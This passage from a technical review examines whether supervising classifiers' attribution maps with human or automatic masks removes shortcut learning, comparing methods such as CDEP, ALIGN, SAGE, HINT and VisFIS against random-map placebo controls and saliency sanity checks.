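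The text experiment had no planted shortcut, so it offers no before-and-after comparison. The network sorted newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Its input gradients picked out much the same words as LIME, a slower method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. Some of those words were sensible ("church"), while others looked like accidents of the data, such as "edu" for atheism and "13" for Christianity. The researchers did not test the effect of masking them.

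### A mask marks a place

The corner squares are an easy case because they never overlap the digit. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) includes a harder case, in which each digit has its own colour during training and the test images reverse the colours.

An ordinary network got 0.1% of these test images right. Guessing would give 10%, so the network must have followed the colour almost every time. A network trained with the Ross penalty also got 0.1%. When the shortcut was a corner square instead of a colour, the same penalty raised accuracy from 52.8% to 99.0%.

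The likely reason is that an annotation mask marks a region of the image, and here the digit's colour and shape occupy the same region. A network can therefore satisfy the mask fully by using only the digit's pixels, yet still classify the digit by colour alone.

Other kinds of supervision did better on the coloured digits. Concept distillation, which uses examples of a concept such as colour instead of marked regions, reached 50.9%. Yang and colleagues reached 64.9% with masks from a vision-language model, which turns a written prompt such as "digit" into a map of where the digit is. For the coloured digits, they trimmed each mask to a thin band along the digit's edges to push the network towards using shape. For the corner squares, they included "corner patch" in their list of background prompts. Using prompts saved them the work of drawing masks, but they still had to know what the shortcut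 was.

Real shortcuts can be of either kind. A metal tag on an X-ray is like a corner square, while a patient's age is more like a digit's colour, because a child's lungs fill the same pixels as any pneumonia in them.

### Shortcuts that came with the data

In *Interpretations are useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues worked with a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. In a popular collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain colourful patches and none of the cancer images do. The researchers located the patches with a standard segmentation algorithm, then used a method called CDEP to penalize any importance the network gave to the patches.

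A later review, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), gives the results averaged over three training runs. The treated network had an AUC of 0.95 on test images without patches and 0.97 on all test images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cancers it detected with the share of its cancer predictions that were correct, was 0.73 on both sets. An ordinary network scored lower on both sets.

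This test is weaker than the one with random grey squares. Every patched image in the collection is benign, so removing those images from the test set can't show whether the network would call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it. That is the most dangerous mistake, and someone would have to paste patches onto cancer images to check for it.

Rieger and colleagues also applied CDEP to coloured digits, film reviews and a measure of fairness. On the coloured digits in Yang and colleagues' comparison, CDEP reached 31.0%, whereas the gradient penalty had not helped. The kind of map a penalty uses can therefore matter a lot, even when the shortcut is the same.

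Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied plant disease in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*. Plant scientists on the team helped design and measure the dataset and took part in the biological analysis. The team also ran a user study. Heo and colleagues' leaf task poses a similar problem. The gradient penalty improved results there, but the gain fell far short of the clean recovery on corner squares.

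For text, *ER-Test* (2022) aimed to improve how researchers evaluate these methods. Most earlier studies measured accuracy mainly on held-out data from the training source, where a shortcut still works, and the few tests on other data were small.

*ER-Test* adds three kinds of out-of-distribution test for text classifiers. The first uses whole datasets the model has never seen. The second uses contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its correct label. The third uses functional tests, which check one skill at a time, such as handling negation. The gains from supervising explanations appeared mainly in these tests rather than on data from the training source.

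### Which map to supervise, and at which layer

Practitioners therefore have many choices to make. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared many of them in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, using two large photo collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, where one image can contain several kinds of object. Their masks were bounding boxes, which take much less work to draw than outlines.

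They tried four losses. One penalizes attribution outside the box, as Ross and colleagues did. Another rewards attribution inside the box and ignores the rest. A third, the L1 loss, pushes the map to fill the box evenly. The fourth is their own "energy" loss, which maximizes the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}$$

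Here $A^+_{hw}$ is the positive part of the map at pixel $(h,w)$, and $M_{hw}$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The energy loss does not constrain what the network highlights within the box.

The energy loss gave the best energy scores, but this is close to circular because it optimizes that score. The L1 loss gave the best overlap between map and box, which is also roughly what it optimizes. More usefully, models trained with the energy loss also placed more of their attribution on the object itself when the box contained some background, and their results hardly worsened when Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 50%.

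The type of network mattered at least as much as the loss. When maps were supervised at the input pixels, the best results came from B-cos networks, which multiply the input by weights that depend on that input, so each pixel's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly. One B-cos network put 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and an F1 score of 69.0% for the best ordinary network. Supervising the final layer improved the maps of every type of network tested. For B-cos networks, supervising a middle layer instead of the input gave similar maps and made training 1.7 times as fast.

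Networks with better maps usually lost some accuracy, though there were exceptions, including one that gained 7.2 points of energy and 1.4 points of F1. Rao and colleagues give a sensible explanation for the loss. The test photos come from the same source as the training photos, so context such as a road behind a car still helps, and the penalty discourages the network from using it. Boxes on just 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL training data, were enough to raise energy by up to 23.0 points, with a loss of 0.3 points of F1.

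Rao and colleagues' most informative experiment is a small one in which the known shortcut is the background. In the Waterbirds-100 training images, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water, but in the test images either bird can appear on either background. The researchers trained one set of networks with attribution guided towards the bird and another with it guided towards the background. They used boxes on 1% of the images and averaged over four runs.

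The labels were the same in both cases, because "waterbird" and "water" pick out the same training images. Only the masks differed. That makes waterbirds on land a direct test of what the masks did:

| Guidance (energy loss) | Answers that follow the bird (%) | Answers that follow the background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the bird | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| None | 43.4 | 56.6 |
| Towards the background | 37.2 | 62.8 |

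Opposite masks moved the same kind of network in opposite directions, with a gap of 19 points. A penalty that only smoothed the network would not do that, so the content of the masks must have mattered. But the effect was modest, because even with the right masks the network got 44% of waterbirds on land wrong.

### Masks that nobody drew

More recent work tries to remove the human annotator. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, propose a system called ALIGN, in which a second, smaller network learns to draw the masks. It aims for masks $M(x)$ that make this difference as close to 1 as possible:

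$$f_y(x \odot M(x)) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M(x)))$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. It should be high when the classifier is given only the region the mask keeps, and low when it is given only the rest. Two further terms keep the masks small and smooth. Training alternates between updating the mask network's masks and training the classifier to bring its Grad-CAM maps closer to them.

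Hong and colleagues argue that automatic masks from a general-purpose segmentation model can do harm, because that model segments images without information about the task. To test this, they blurred everything outside the mask and measured accuracy on the resulting images. On one dataset, an ordinary classifier scored 80.0% with masks from the Segment Anything Model and 85.9% with ALIGN's masks. This comparison favours ALIGN somewhat, since its mask network is trained to keep whatever a classifier needs.

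They also trained classifiers with different masks. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the four photo collections that make up the VLCS benchmark:

| Masks used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Segment Anything | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned (ALIGN) | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

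On these four collections, masks from outside sources mostly lowered accuracy, although Hong and colleagues write that such masks improve on training without masks. Segmentation masks lowered accuracy on all four and raised AUC on only one.

The brightness masks are the study's closest equivalent to a random-mask control, since no one expects the bright pixels of a photo to be the important ones. They still beat the segmentation masks on all four collections and came within 0.01 points of ALIGN on the first. Hong and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so some of these gaps may be noise.

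ALIGN was compared with six other training methods, including ordinary training. When models were trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of 12 pairings and averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. On a second benchmark, with wildlife photos from four locations, it was best in only 1 of 12 pairings and averaged 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training. These results don't seem to support the claim that ALIGN "consistently outperforms" the other methods.

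Learned masks could also, in principle, reinforce a shortcut when used for oversight. Suppose a hospital tag is enough to predict the diagnosis. A small mask over the tag would then score very well on ALIGN's objective, because the classifier is confident when the input includes the tag and less confident when it doesn't. The mask network would mark the tag as the important region, and the map penalty would train the classifier to keep using it.

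### Gains with the wrong regions marked

Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, keep the human annotations but drop the attribution maps. The annotations come from experts' mouse markings or eye movements. For each image, they make one copy with the unmarked regions blurred, a second with the marked regions blurred, and a third with everything blurred. The network should give similar answers for the original and the first copy, since both keep the important parts, and similar answers for the second and third copies.

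A second part of the loss does the same to the network's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the image just before the final layer. If $z$ is the embedding of the original, $\tilde z$ that of the copy with the important parts intact and $\tilde z'$ that of the copy with the important parts blurred, the loss is

$$\max\{d(z,\tilde z) - d(z,\tilde z') + \mu,\; 0\}$$

where $d$ is cosine distance and $\mu$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once $\tilde z$ is closer to the original than $\tilde z'$ is, by at least that margin. (A mirrored term treats the fully blurred image as the original.) No step computes an attribution map, so there is no map for training to fool.

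Crum and Czajka compared SAGE with ordinary training and six other ways of using human annotations. The tasks were spotting fake irises, spotting computer-generated faces and finding abnormalities in chest X-rays. They also did something that few studies in this area do, and retrained several of the methods with reversed annotations, which mark everything that the experts left out. The table gives AUC averaged over five runs, for SAGE and the three methods in that check:

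| Method | Annotations | Irises | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 0.878 | 0.474 | 0.832 |
| CYBORG | Correct | 0.886 | 0.531 | 0.840 |
| CYBORG | Reversed | 0.888 | 0.525 | 0.836 |
| Unet+Gaze | Correct | 0.861 | 0.490 | 0.835 |
| Unet+Gaze | Reversed | 0.882 | 0.508 | 0.842 |
| MENTOR | Correct | 0.909 | 0.528 | 0.844 |
| MENTOR | Reversed | 0.893 | 0.458 | 0.842 |
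| SAGE | Correct | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.850 |
| SAGE | Reversed | 0.906 | 0.577 | 0.836 |

CYBORG, which penalizes the distance between the network's map and the human one, did about equally well with reversed and unreversed annotations. Unet+Gaze, which trains an extra branch of the network to predict where people look, did better with the reversed annotations on all three tasks.

Reversing the annotations hurt SAGE most on irises and X-rays, which Crum and Czajka take as evidence that it works by guiding the network to the right features. That is partly true, but SAGE with reversed annotations still beat ordinary training on every task, keeping about 40% of its gain on irises and about 90% on faces. That remaining gain didn't come from the experts' knowledge of where to look. Crum and Czajka didn't try random annotations, which would help separate the effect of wrong guidance from the effect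 of any guidance at all.

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) guides Grad-CAM maps with segmentation masks, most of them checked by people. Its penalty is the average map value outside the object minus the average inside it. Most earlier penalties of this type apply only to values outside the object, so they don't penalize a map for missing part of the object.

They tested six network designs on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. One comparison was with ordinary training. The other used masks from CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text, because several recent methods get their masks that way. Hundal and colleagues found that CLIP's regions were often fragmented or simply in the wrong place. Averaged over the 18 combinations of network and dataset, the results come out like this:

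| Masks used in training | Overlap of map and object (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 85.6 |
| CLIP regions | 5.4 | 87.5 |
| Segmentation masks | 61 | 88.7 |

Overlap here is the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. Training with segmentation masks greatly increased overlap. Networks trained with CLIP regions gained more than half as much accuracy, even though their maps barely overlapped the object. For one network on the pet photos, segmentation masks gave 80.2% overlap and 85.5% accuracy, while CLIP regions gave 3.2% overlap and 85.9% accuracy.

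Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of supervising maps may be better maps, with smaller gains on the task itself. They also ran a deletion test, which blanks out pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. Confidence fell faster when maps were supervised with segmentation masks than with ordinary training, and much faster than with CLIP regions. So the maps trained with masks were better at finding the pixels that the network's predictions depended on.

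The same method improved the maps of agents learning to play a first-person shooter, but the increase in the agents' scores was not statistically significant. None of these tests had a known shortcut or used test data from a different source, and Hundal and colleagues didn't include random masks. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of any benefit came from marking the right object and how much came from adding a penalty.

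The comparisons also leave open whether it is useful to apply the correction through the map. Anyone who can mask a shortcut can also alter those pixels directly. Heo and colleagues did this and got better results than with the gradient penalty. But altering the images doesn't always help. In Crum and Czajka's experiments, training on images with the unmarked regions blurred did worse than ordinary training on all three tasks.

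### When nobody has named the shortcut

A map penalty can weaken, and sometimes remove, a shortcut that someone has identified and masked. These experiments don't show what happens to a shortcut nobody has noticed, because the masks, the test data and often the tuning all depend on knowing what the shortcut is. For example, the Covid team's masks did not address the growing bones in the children's shoulders.

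Ross and colleagues did try one approach, called find-another-explanation, that needs no mask made in advance. They train a network as usual and compute its input gradients. For each image, they build a mask of the input values whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one, usually 2–5% of the values. They then train a second network with a penalty on those values, add the values it relies on to the mask, and train a third. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing. An expert can then choose the network with the best reasons for its predictions.

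On the decoy digits, the second network already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although it was trained without any information about the squares. By the last round, some of the maps had started to highlight the squares again. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy fluctuated from round to round.

On the tiny colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, as you'd hope with no rules left. However, Ross and colleagues had raised the penalty weight from a thousand to a million for that round, and they warn that this may make the accuracy misleading. Pope's proposed test of saliency methods, which penalizes every useful feature and checks whether accuracy collapses, would have the same problem. A collapse could mean that the map showed every useful feature, or only that the penalty was too strong.

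The method also doesn't include a way to choose between the networks it finds. In the experiment with tumours and irises, the first network had high training accuracy but relied heavily on the irises to diagnose cancer. The later networks did better once the irises were removed, but their training accuracy was lower, so choosing by training accuracy would have meant picking the first network.

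## Placebo controls: training on random and wrong maps

A map penalty gives the network information about where the evidence is, but it also adds a term to the loss, which would affect the network even if the information were worthless. A placebo control separates these two effects by keeping the extra term and replacing people's maps with random or wrong ones. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the maps didn't cause the rise. Crum and Czajka's reversed annotations were a control of this kind. The best-known placebo experiment, in visual question answering, overturned the accepted explanation for two record-setting methods.

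### Guessing from the question

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, and picks an answer from a long list. Many of the answers are easy to guess without the photograph. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so models tend to output "tennis" whatever the photograph shows.

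Researchers built the dataset VQA-CPv2 ("CP" stands for "changing priors") to expose this habit. It rearranges the questions of an older dataset, VQAv2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For instance, "no" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. UpDn, the standard model in this line of work, scores about 64% on VQAv2 but only about 40% on VQA-CPv2.

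The shortcut is in the words of the question, but the attribution maps cover only the picture, so nobody can mask the shortcut the way a doctor could mask a metal tag. Training might still reduce the network's reliance on the question indirectly, by making it more sensitive to the right part of the picture.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this with maps from an earlier experiment, in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. The maps covered about 6% of the data. UpDn uses an object detector to divide each picture into regions and describe each region with a list of numbers, so the network's own map has one score per region:

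$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ij}}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the network's score for answer $a$, and $v_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number describing region $i$. The HINT method compares the regions' scores with the human map two regions at a time. Whenever two scores are in the opposite order from the human map, the loss grows by the difference between them.

Wu and Mooney's method, SCR, starts from a short list of objects that probably matter, rather than a full ranking. It trains the network so that at least one listed object affects the correct answer as much as anything off the list. When the network ranks a wrong answer above the right one, SCR then penalizes the wrong answer for depending on the object that best supports the right one. In their example, a man is eating a banana, but the network outputs "hot dog", and the banana is the region that most influences that answer.

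Both methods produced large gains on VQA-CPv2. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, and SCR reached 49.5%. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their models "learn to make decisions using similar evidence as humans", and two results gave this some support. On new images, the rank correlation between the network's map and the human one rose from −0.09 to 0.18. When they applied HINT to image captioning, crowdworkers judging from the maps found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the ordinary model more reasonable in 33.1%.

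They also tried supervising the model's attention weights, which determine how much each region contributes to a pooled summary of the picture. That left accuracy at 39.4%. They attributed this to attention being a less faithful map. Its rank correlation with the effect of hiding each region was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

Wu and Mooney also made lists automatically, from the nouns in each question and answer. On average these lists contained only 57% of the objects on the lists made from people's written explanations, yet SCR still reached 48.5% with them, only one point lower than with the lists from explanations.

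### The same gain from nonsense

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with three kinds of wrong map. The first was the human map inverted, so that each region's importance $s$ became $1 - s$. The second gave every region a random importance between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout training. The third drew new random numbers every epoch (each full pass through the training examples), so the network never had a stable target. They also tested a penalty that uses no maps at all. These are the accuracies on VQA-CPv2, in percent, averaged over five runs:

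| Maps used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Ordinary training gave 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set. Every kind of map, whether right, backwards or noise, therefore added eight or nine percentage points on the test set. No two kinds of map differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.3).

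Two networks can have equal accuracy while getting different questions right, so Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often two networks were both right or both wrong. Networks trained with HINT on human maps agreed with those trained with HINT on wrong maps on 90–92% of test questions, and with ordinarily trained networks on 84%. Networks trained on different wrong maps agreed with each other on 94–97%. So human maps had some effect of their own on which questions HINT got right, but that effect didn't improve accuracy.

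Training on human maps did improve the networks' own maps. On VQA-CPv2, the rank correlation between HINT's maps and human judgements was 0.102 with human maps, 0.051 with fixed random maps and −0.005 with inverted ones. Someone judging these networks by their maps would have correctly picked out the one trained on human maps, but drawn the wrong conclusion about its accuracy.

Even the best maps weren't very good. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three that people considered most relevant. By this standard, the best version of HINT properly grounded only 29.76% of its correct answers, and the best version of SCR only 19.78%.

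### Why would nonsense help?

The training column of the table shows that all of these networks fit their training data much worse than the ordinary network did. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss helps only by interfering with training. In their account, this partly reduces the network's bias toward answers that were common in training, which improves results on a test set where different answers are common. The extra loss would then be a regularizer, meaning something that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

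If they are right, the same methods should do harm when the common answers stay the same. They did. On VQAv2, ordinary training scored 64.4% on the validation set, and every version of HINT and SCR scored between 59.1% and 61.5% when trained only on the examples that had maps. (Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight improvement on VQAv2, but they had continued training on the full dataset.)

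The scores by question type also fit this explanation. Nearly all the improvement on VQA-CPv2 came from yes/no questions, where ordinary training scored 41.1%, HINT with human maps 65.2% and SCR with random maps 74.7%. A network can easily gain this much without using the picture. Suppose 70% of the training answers are "no" and 70% of the test answers are "yes". A network that always outputs "no" scores 30% on the test. If it loses this bias and answers at random, it scores 50%.

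Although the totals are equal, human maps did better than random ones on the harder questions, which call for neither a number nor a yes or no. On these, SCR scored 48.0% with human maps and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training and 47.8% for the penalty with no maps. Random maps seem to have made the network's answers worse, while human maps and the penalty with no maps did not.

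That penalty is almost comically simple. It trains the network towards the correct answers and, at the same time, towards a score of zero for every answer:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no targets. $P$ is the network's list of answer scores, and $A$ is the list of correct scores. This method reached 48.9% on the test set when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, which is higher than HINT with human maps and within 0.2 points of SCR.

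How the method works is less clear than the result. For an answer whose correct score is $t$, the loss is lowest at $P = t/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a flexible network trained to this minimum would halve all its scores, which wouldn't change the answer it ranks first. The gain must therefore depend on what happens before the network reaches that minimum, and Shrestha and colleagues offer their account of forgetting as a hypothesis.

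Quintin Pope first guessed that networks benefit from depending on few parts of their input, whichever parts those are. He later suggested instead that training on random maps shrinks the network's input gradients, which makes the network smoother. This second explanation would fit Heo and colleagues' theorems on smoothing and Ghitu and colleagues' results on weight decay.

HINT's loss gives his second guess some support. If the target ranking is random and changes every epoch, any two regions are in the "wrong" order half the time, so the average penalty is

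$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j}\big|S(a,v_i) - S(a,v_j)\big|$$

This is zero only when all regions have the same score, so redrawn random maps push the network towards responding evenly to the whole picture. However, the zero-score penalty contains no gradients, so any smoothing it causes must be indirect. It also isn't obvious why a smoother response to the picture would make a network forget a habit it learned from the questions.

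These results don't show that masks in general are placebos. Training on opposite masks moved Rao and colleagues' networks in opposite directions, but those masks marked the shortcut itself, which masks could not do in VQA-CPv2.

### A method that needs real maps

Shrestha and colleagues recommended that future work run the same controls, and Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, did. Their method adds four objectives to the usual loss. Take the question "What colour is the ball?", where the important region is the ball:

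- **Sufficiency:** the network should still answer correctly when training hides everything except the ball.
- **Uncertainty:** when training hides the ball, the network should spread its confidence evenly over all possible answers.
- **Invariance:** the network's map should be zero everywhere except on the ball.
- **Alignment:** the network's whole map should resemble the human one.

In symbols, the full loss is

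$$\lambda_1 L_{task} + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}\big(f(x_e), y\big) + \lambda_3\,\text{KL}\big(U, f(x_u)\big) - \lambda_4\cos(e,\tilde e) + \lambda_5\|\tilde e_u\|_1$$

CE is cross-entropy. The input $x_e$ keeps only the important regions and $x_u$ only the unimportant ones, with a vector of −1s in place of each hidden region. $U$ gives every answer the same probability, and KL measures how far the network's answer distribution is from it. The human map is $e$, the network's map is $\tilde e$, and $\tilde e_u$ is the part of the network's map that covers unimportant regions. (The printed version has a plus sign before the cosine, which would drive the two maps apart, but the description makes the aim clear.)

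Only the alignment and invariance objectives supervise an attribution map. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the input and supervise the model's answer, much like Heo and colleagues' perturbation training.

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks. GQA has real photographs and questions that a program wrote from lists of the objects in them. VQA-HAT has the human sharpening maps that HINT used, and there they tested only the harder questions, leaving out yes/no and number questions. These are the out-of-distribution accuracies, in percent:

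| Training method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random regions hidden, no maps | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS, real maps | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS beat the best method without maps by 4.7 points in out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, and by less on the other datasets. It also improved accuracy on ordinary test data. With LXMERT, a stronger model, the out-of-distribution gain on CLEVR-XAI was only 1.07 points. HINT and SCR did not reliably beat training without maps, which agrees with what Shrestha and colleagues found.

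With random maps, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. This shows that not just any map will help, but random maps are a poor placebo because they harm training. If the question is about the color of a red ball, and the sufficiency objective hides the ball and keeps a chair, the network has to learn to answer "red" from the chair. The 10.5-point gap between real and random maps on CLEVR-XAI therefore exaggerates what the real maps contributed, and the 4.7-point gain over ordinary training is a fairer measure.

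Ying and colleagues also randomized the maps for one objective at a time and left the other three with real maps. This is the most informative control in the study. The results below are out-of-distribution accuracies on CLEVR-XAI, where ordinary training scored 36.80% and the full method 43.78%:

| Objective | Used alone, real maps | Full method, random maps for this objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 36.70 |
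| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 41.87 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 44.20 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 39.58 |

The invariance objective, the one most like the original penalty from Ross and colleagues, worked at least as well with random maps as with correct ones. So in this setting, whatever the classic map penalty contributed didn't depend on marking the right regions.

Alignment did depend on the right maps, since randomizing its maps lowered the full method's score by 4.2 points. It was also the best single objective. But it overlaps with what the network learns from changed inputs through the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives. Those two together reached 41.54%, and adding both map objectives raised this by 2.2 points.

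### Good maps and good answers

When Ying and colleagues compared whole models, they found little evidence for the usual explanation of such gains, which is that the network's maps become more like people's. The correlation between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy was 0.14 ± 0.19. The full method's maps were less plausible than those from ordinary training, with a rank correlation with human maps of 0.23 compared with 0.29.

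A pattern appeared only when they sorted 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the map was. They tested faithfulness by checking whether the network's confidence stayed the same when only the map's highest-ranked regions were kept, and fell when those regions were removed. Among the most faithful maps, predictions with the most plausible maps were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible maps about 12.5%. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy.

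Ying and colleagues caution that this may not be causal. Part of it may come from how they set up the comparison. The human map marks evidence for the correct answer, while the network's map explains whatever answer the network gave, so a faithful map of a wrong answer will often highlight something else. Someone checking a model can still learn from the result that a sensible map is evidence of a correct answer only if the map has passed a separate test of faithfulness.

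The most faithful map isn't necessarily the best one to train on. When Ying and colleagues chose a map for VisFIS, plain gradients gave the best accuracy, although other methods, such as keeping one region at a time and measuring the effect, scored better on faithfulness.

They also measured three "right for the right reasons" metrics, which researchers use to judge whether a model reasons properly: accuracy when the input contains only important regions, how often the answer stays the same when unimportant regions are added, and confidence when the input contains only unimportant regions. VisFIS improved these by 27.8, 13.8 and 11.5 points respectively, which isn't surprising because its objectives train for nearly the same things.

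The three metrics predicted out-of-distribution accuracy poorly, so they can't substitute for an out-of-distribution test. Across a large set of UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding the three metrics to the prediction gave 0.852. Individually, the metrics had correlations of 0.333, 0.157 and 0.021. Training with the uncertainty objective alone shows how this can happen, since it cut the network's confidence on unimportant regions from 55% to 4% but raised out-of-distribution accuracy by only 1.5 points.

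### Were the tests fair to the maps?

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that all these experiments underestimate the benefit of real maps. The network never receives the photograph, only an object detector's description of it, and the detector makes many mistakes. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of training questions had a description containing everything needed to answer them. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, a human map that highlights the cow trains the network to base the answer "cow" on the label "horse".

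Matching maps to regions by location makes this worse. On average, 5.4 regions per training question overlapped enough with the relevant objects to count as important, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

Reich and Schultz replaced the detector's numbers with readable descriptions of each object's name, attributes and position, so that they could correct them. They then corrected the training descriptions, adding missing objects and fixing wrong names, and left the test descriptions alone. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy, in percent, on the test questions whose descriptions happened to be complete:

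| Training method | Original descriptions | Corrected descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| Attention supervision | 55.25 | 66.17 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 64.34 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 |

Correcting the descriptions added 6.6 points without any map supervision, more than any of the maps did. With the corrected descriptions, the gain from VisFIS also grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and attention supervision, which Selvaraju and colleagues had dismissed, went from slightly harmful to clearly helpful.

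This comparison has no random maps, so regularization could still explain some of the gain. The nearest thing to a control is a version with the same corrected descriptions but looser maps, matched by location only. With the looser maps, VisFIS scored 66.40% instead of 68.84%, and HINT scored 63.43% instead of 64.17%. Both methods did better with the more accurate maps, as you'd expect if the maps' content matters, but even the looser maps were better than no maps.

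The benefits didn't carry over consistently to VQA-HAT. Its annotations cover only 80 kinds of object, and its questions often require common sense, so it's harder to determine what information is needed to answer them. Reich and Schultz recommend GQA for this kind of analysis, so their defence of maps is limited to questions whose relevant objects are easy to list.

A second criticism is aimed at the tests. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, reason that if a test requires a model to use the relevant part of the picture, the model should almost never answer correctly without good grounding. All four out-of-distribution tests they checked failed this standard. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. Because a model can answer so many questions correctly without good grounding,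 accuracy on this test can't show whether grounding has improved.

The replacement, GQA-AUG, keeps each question but edits the description of the object it is about, so that the correct answer changes. If the question is about an animal and the answer is "cat", the edit turns the cat into a dog, a bird or something else from the same category. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original examples to 16.3% on the edited ones. Correct answers with bad grounding made up 3.7% of the total. Training on corrected descriptions, with no map supervision, raised accuracy on the edited examples to 64.4%.

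GQA-AUG would be a better test for repeating the placebo experiment. Forgetting that "no" is a common answer doesn't improve a model's score there, so if HINT and SCR still did as well with random maps as with human ones, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the test.

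## Whether a corrected map means corrected behaviour

A doctor who has corrected a network's maps can read them as a description of what the network now does only if such maps reflect the network at all. Researchers test this by scrambling the network to see whether the map changes, deleting what the map highlights to see how the output responds, or planting a shortcut so that they know in advance what the map should show.

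### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. This erases what a network learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network.

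In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like, because its labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar if they ignored the plus and minus signs of the scores. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. The shape persists partly because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies by each pixel's brightness, so a black pixel scores zero in any network. For a white digit on a black background, the nonzero scores therefore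 all fall within the digit.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds these tests, and that some of the failures may be caused by the tasks rather than by faults in the maps.

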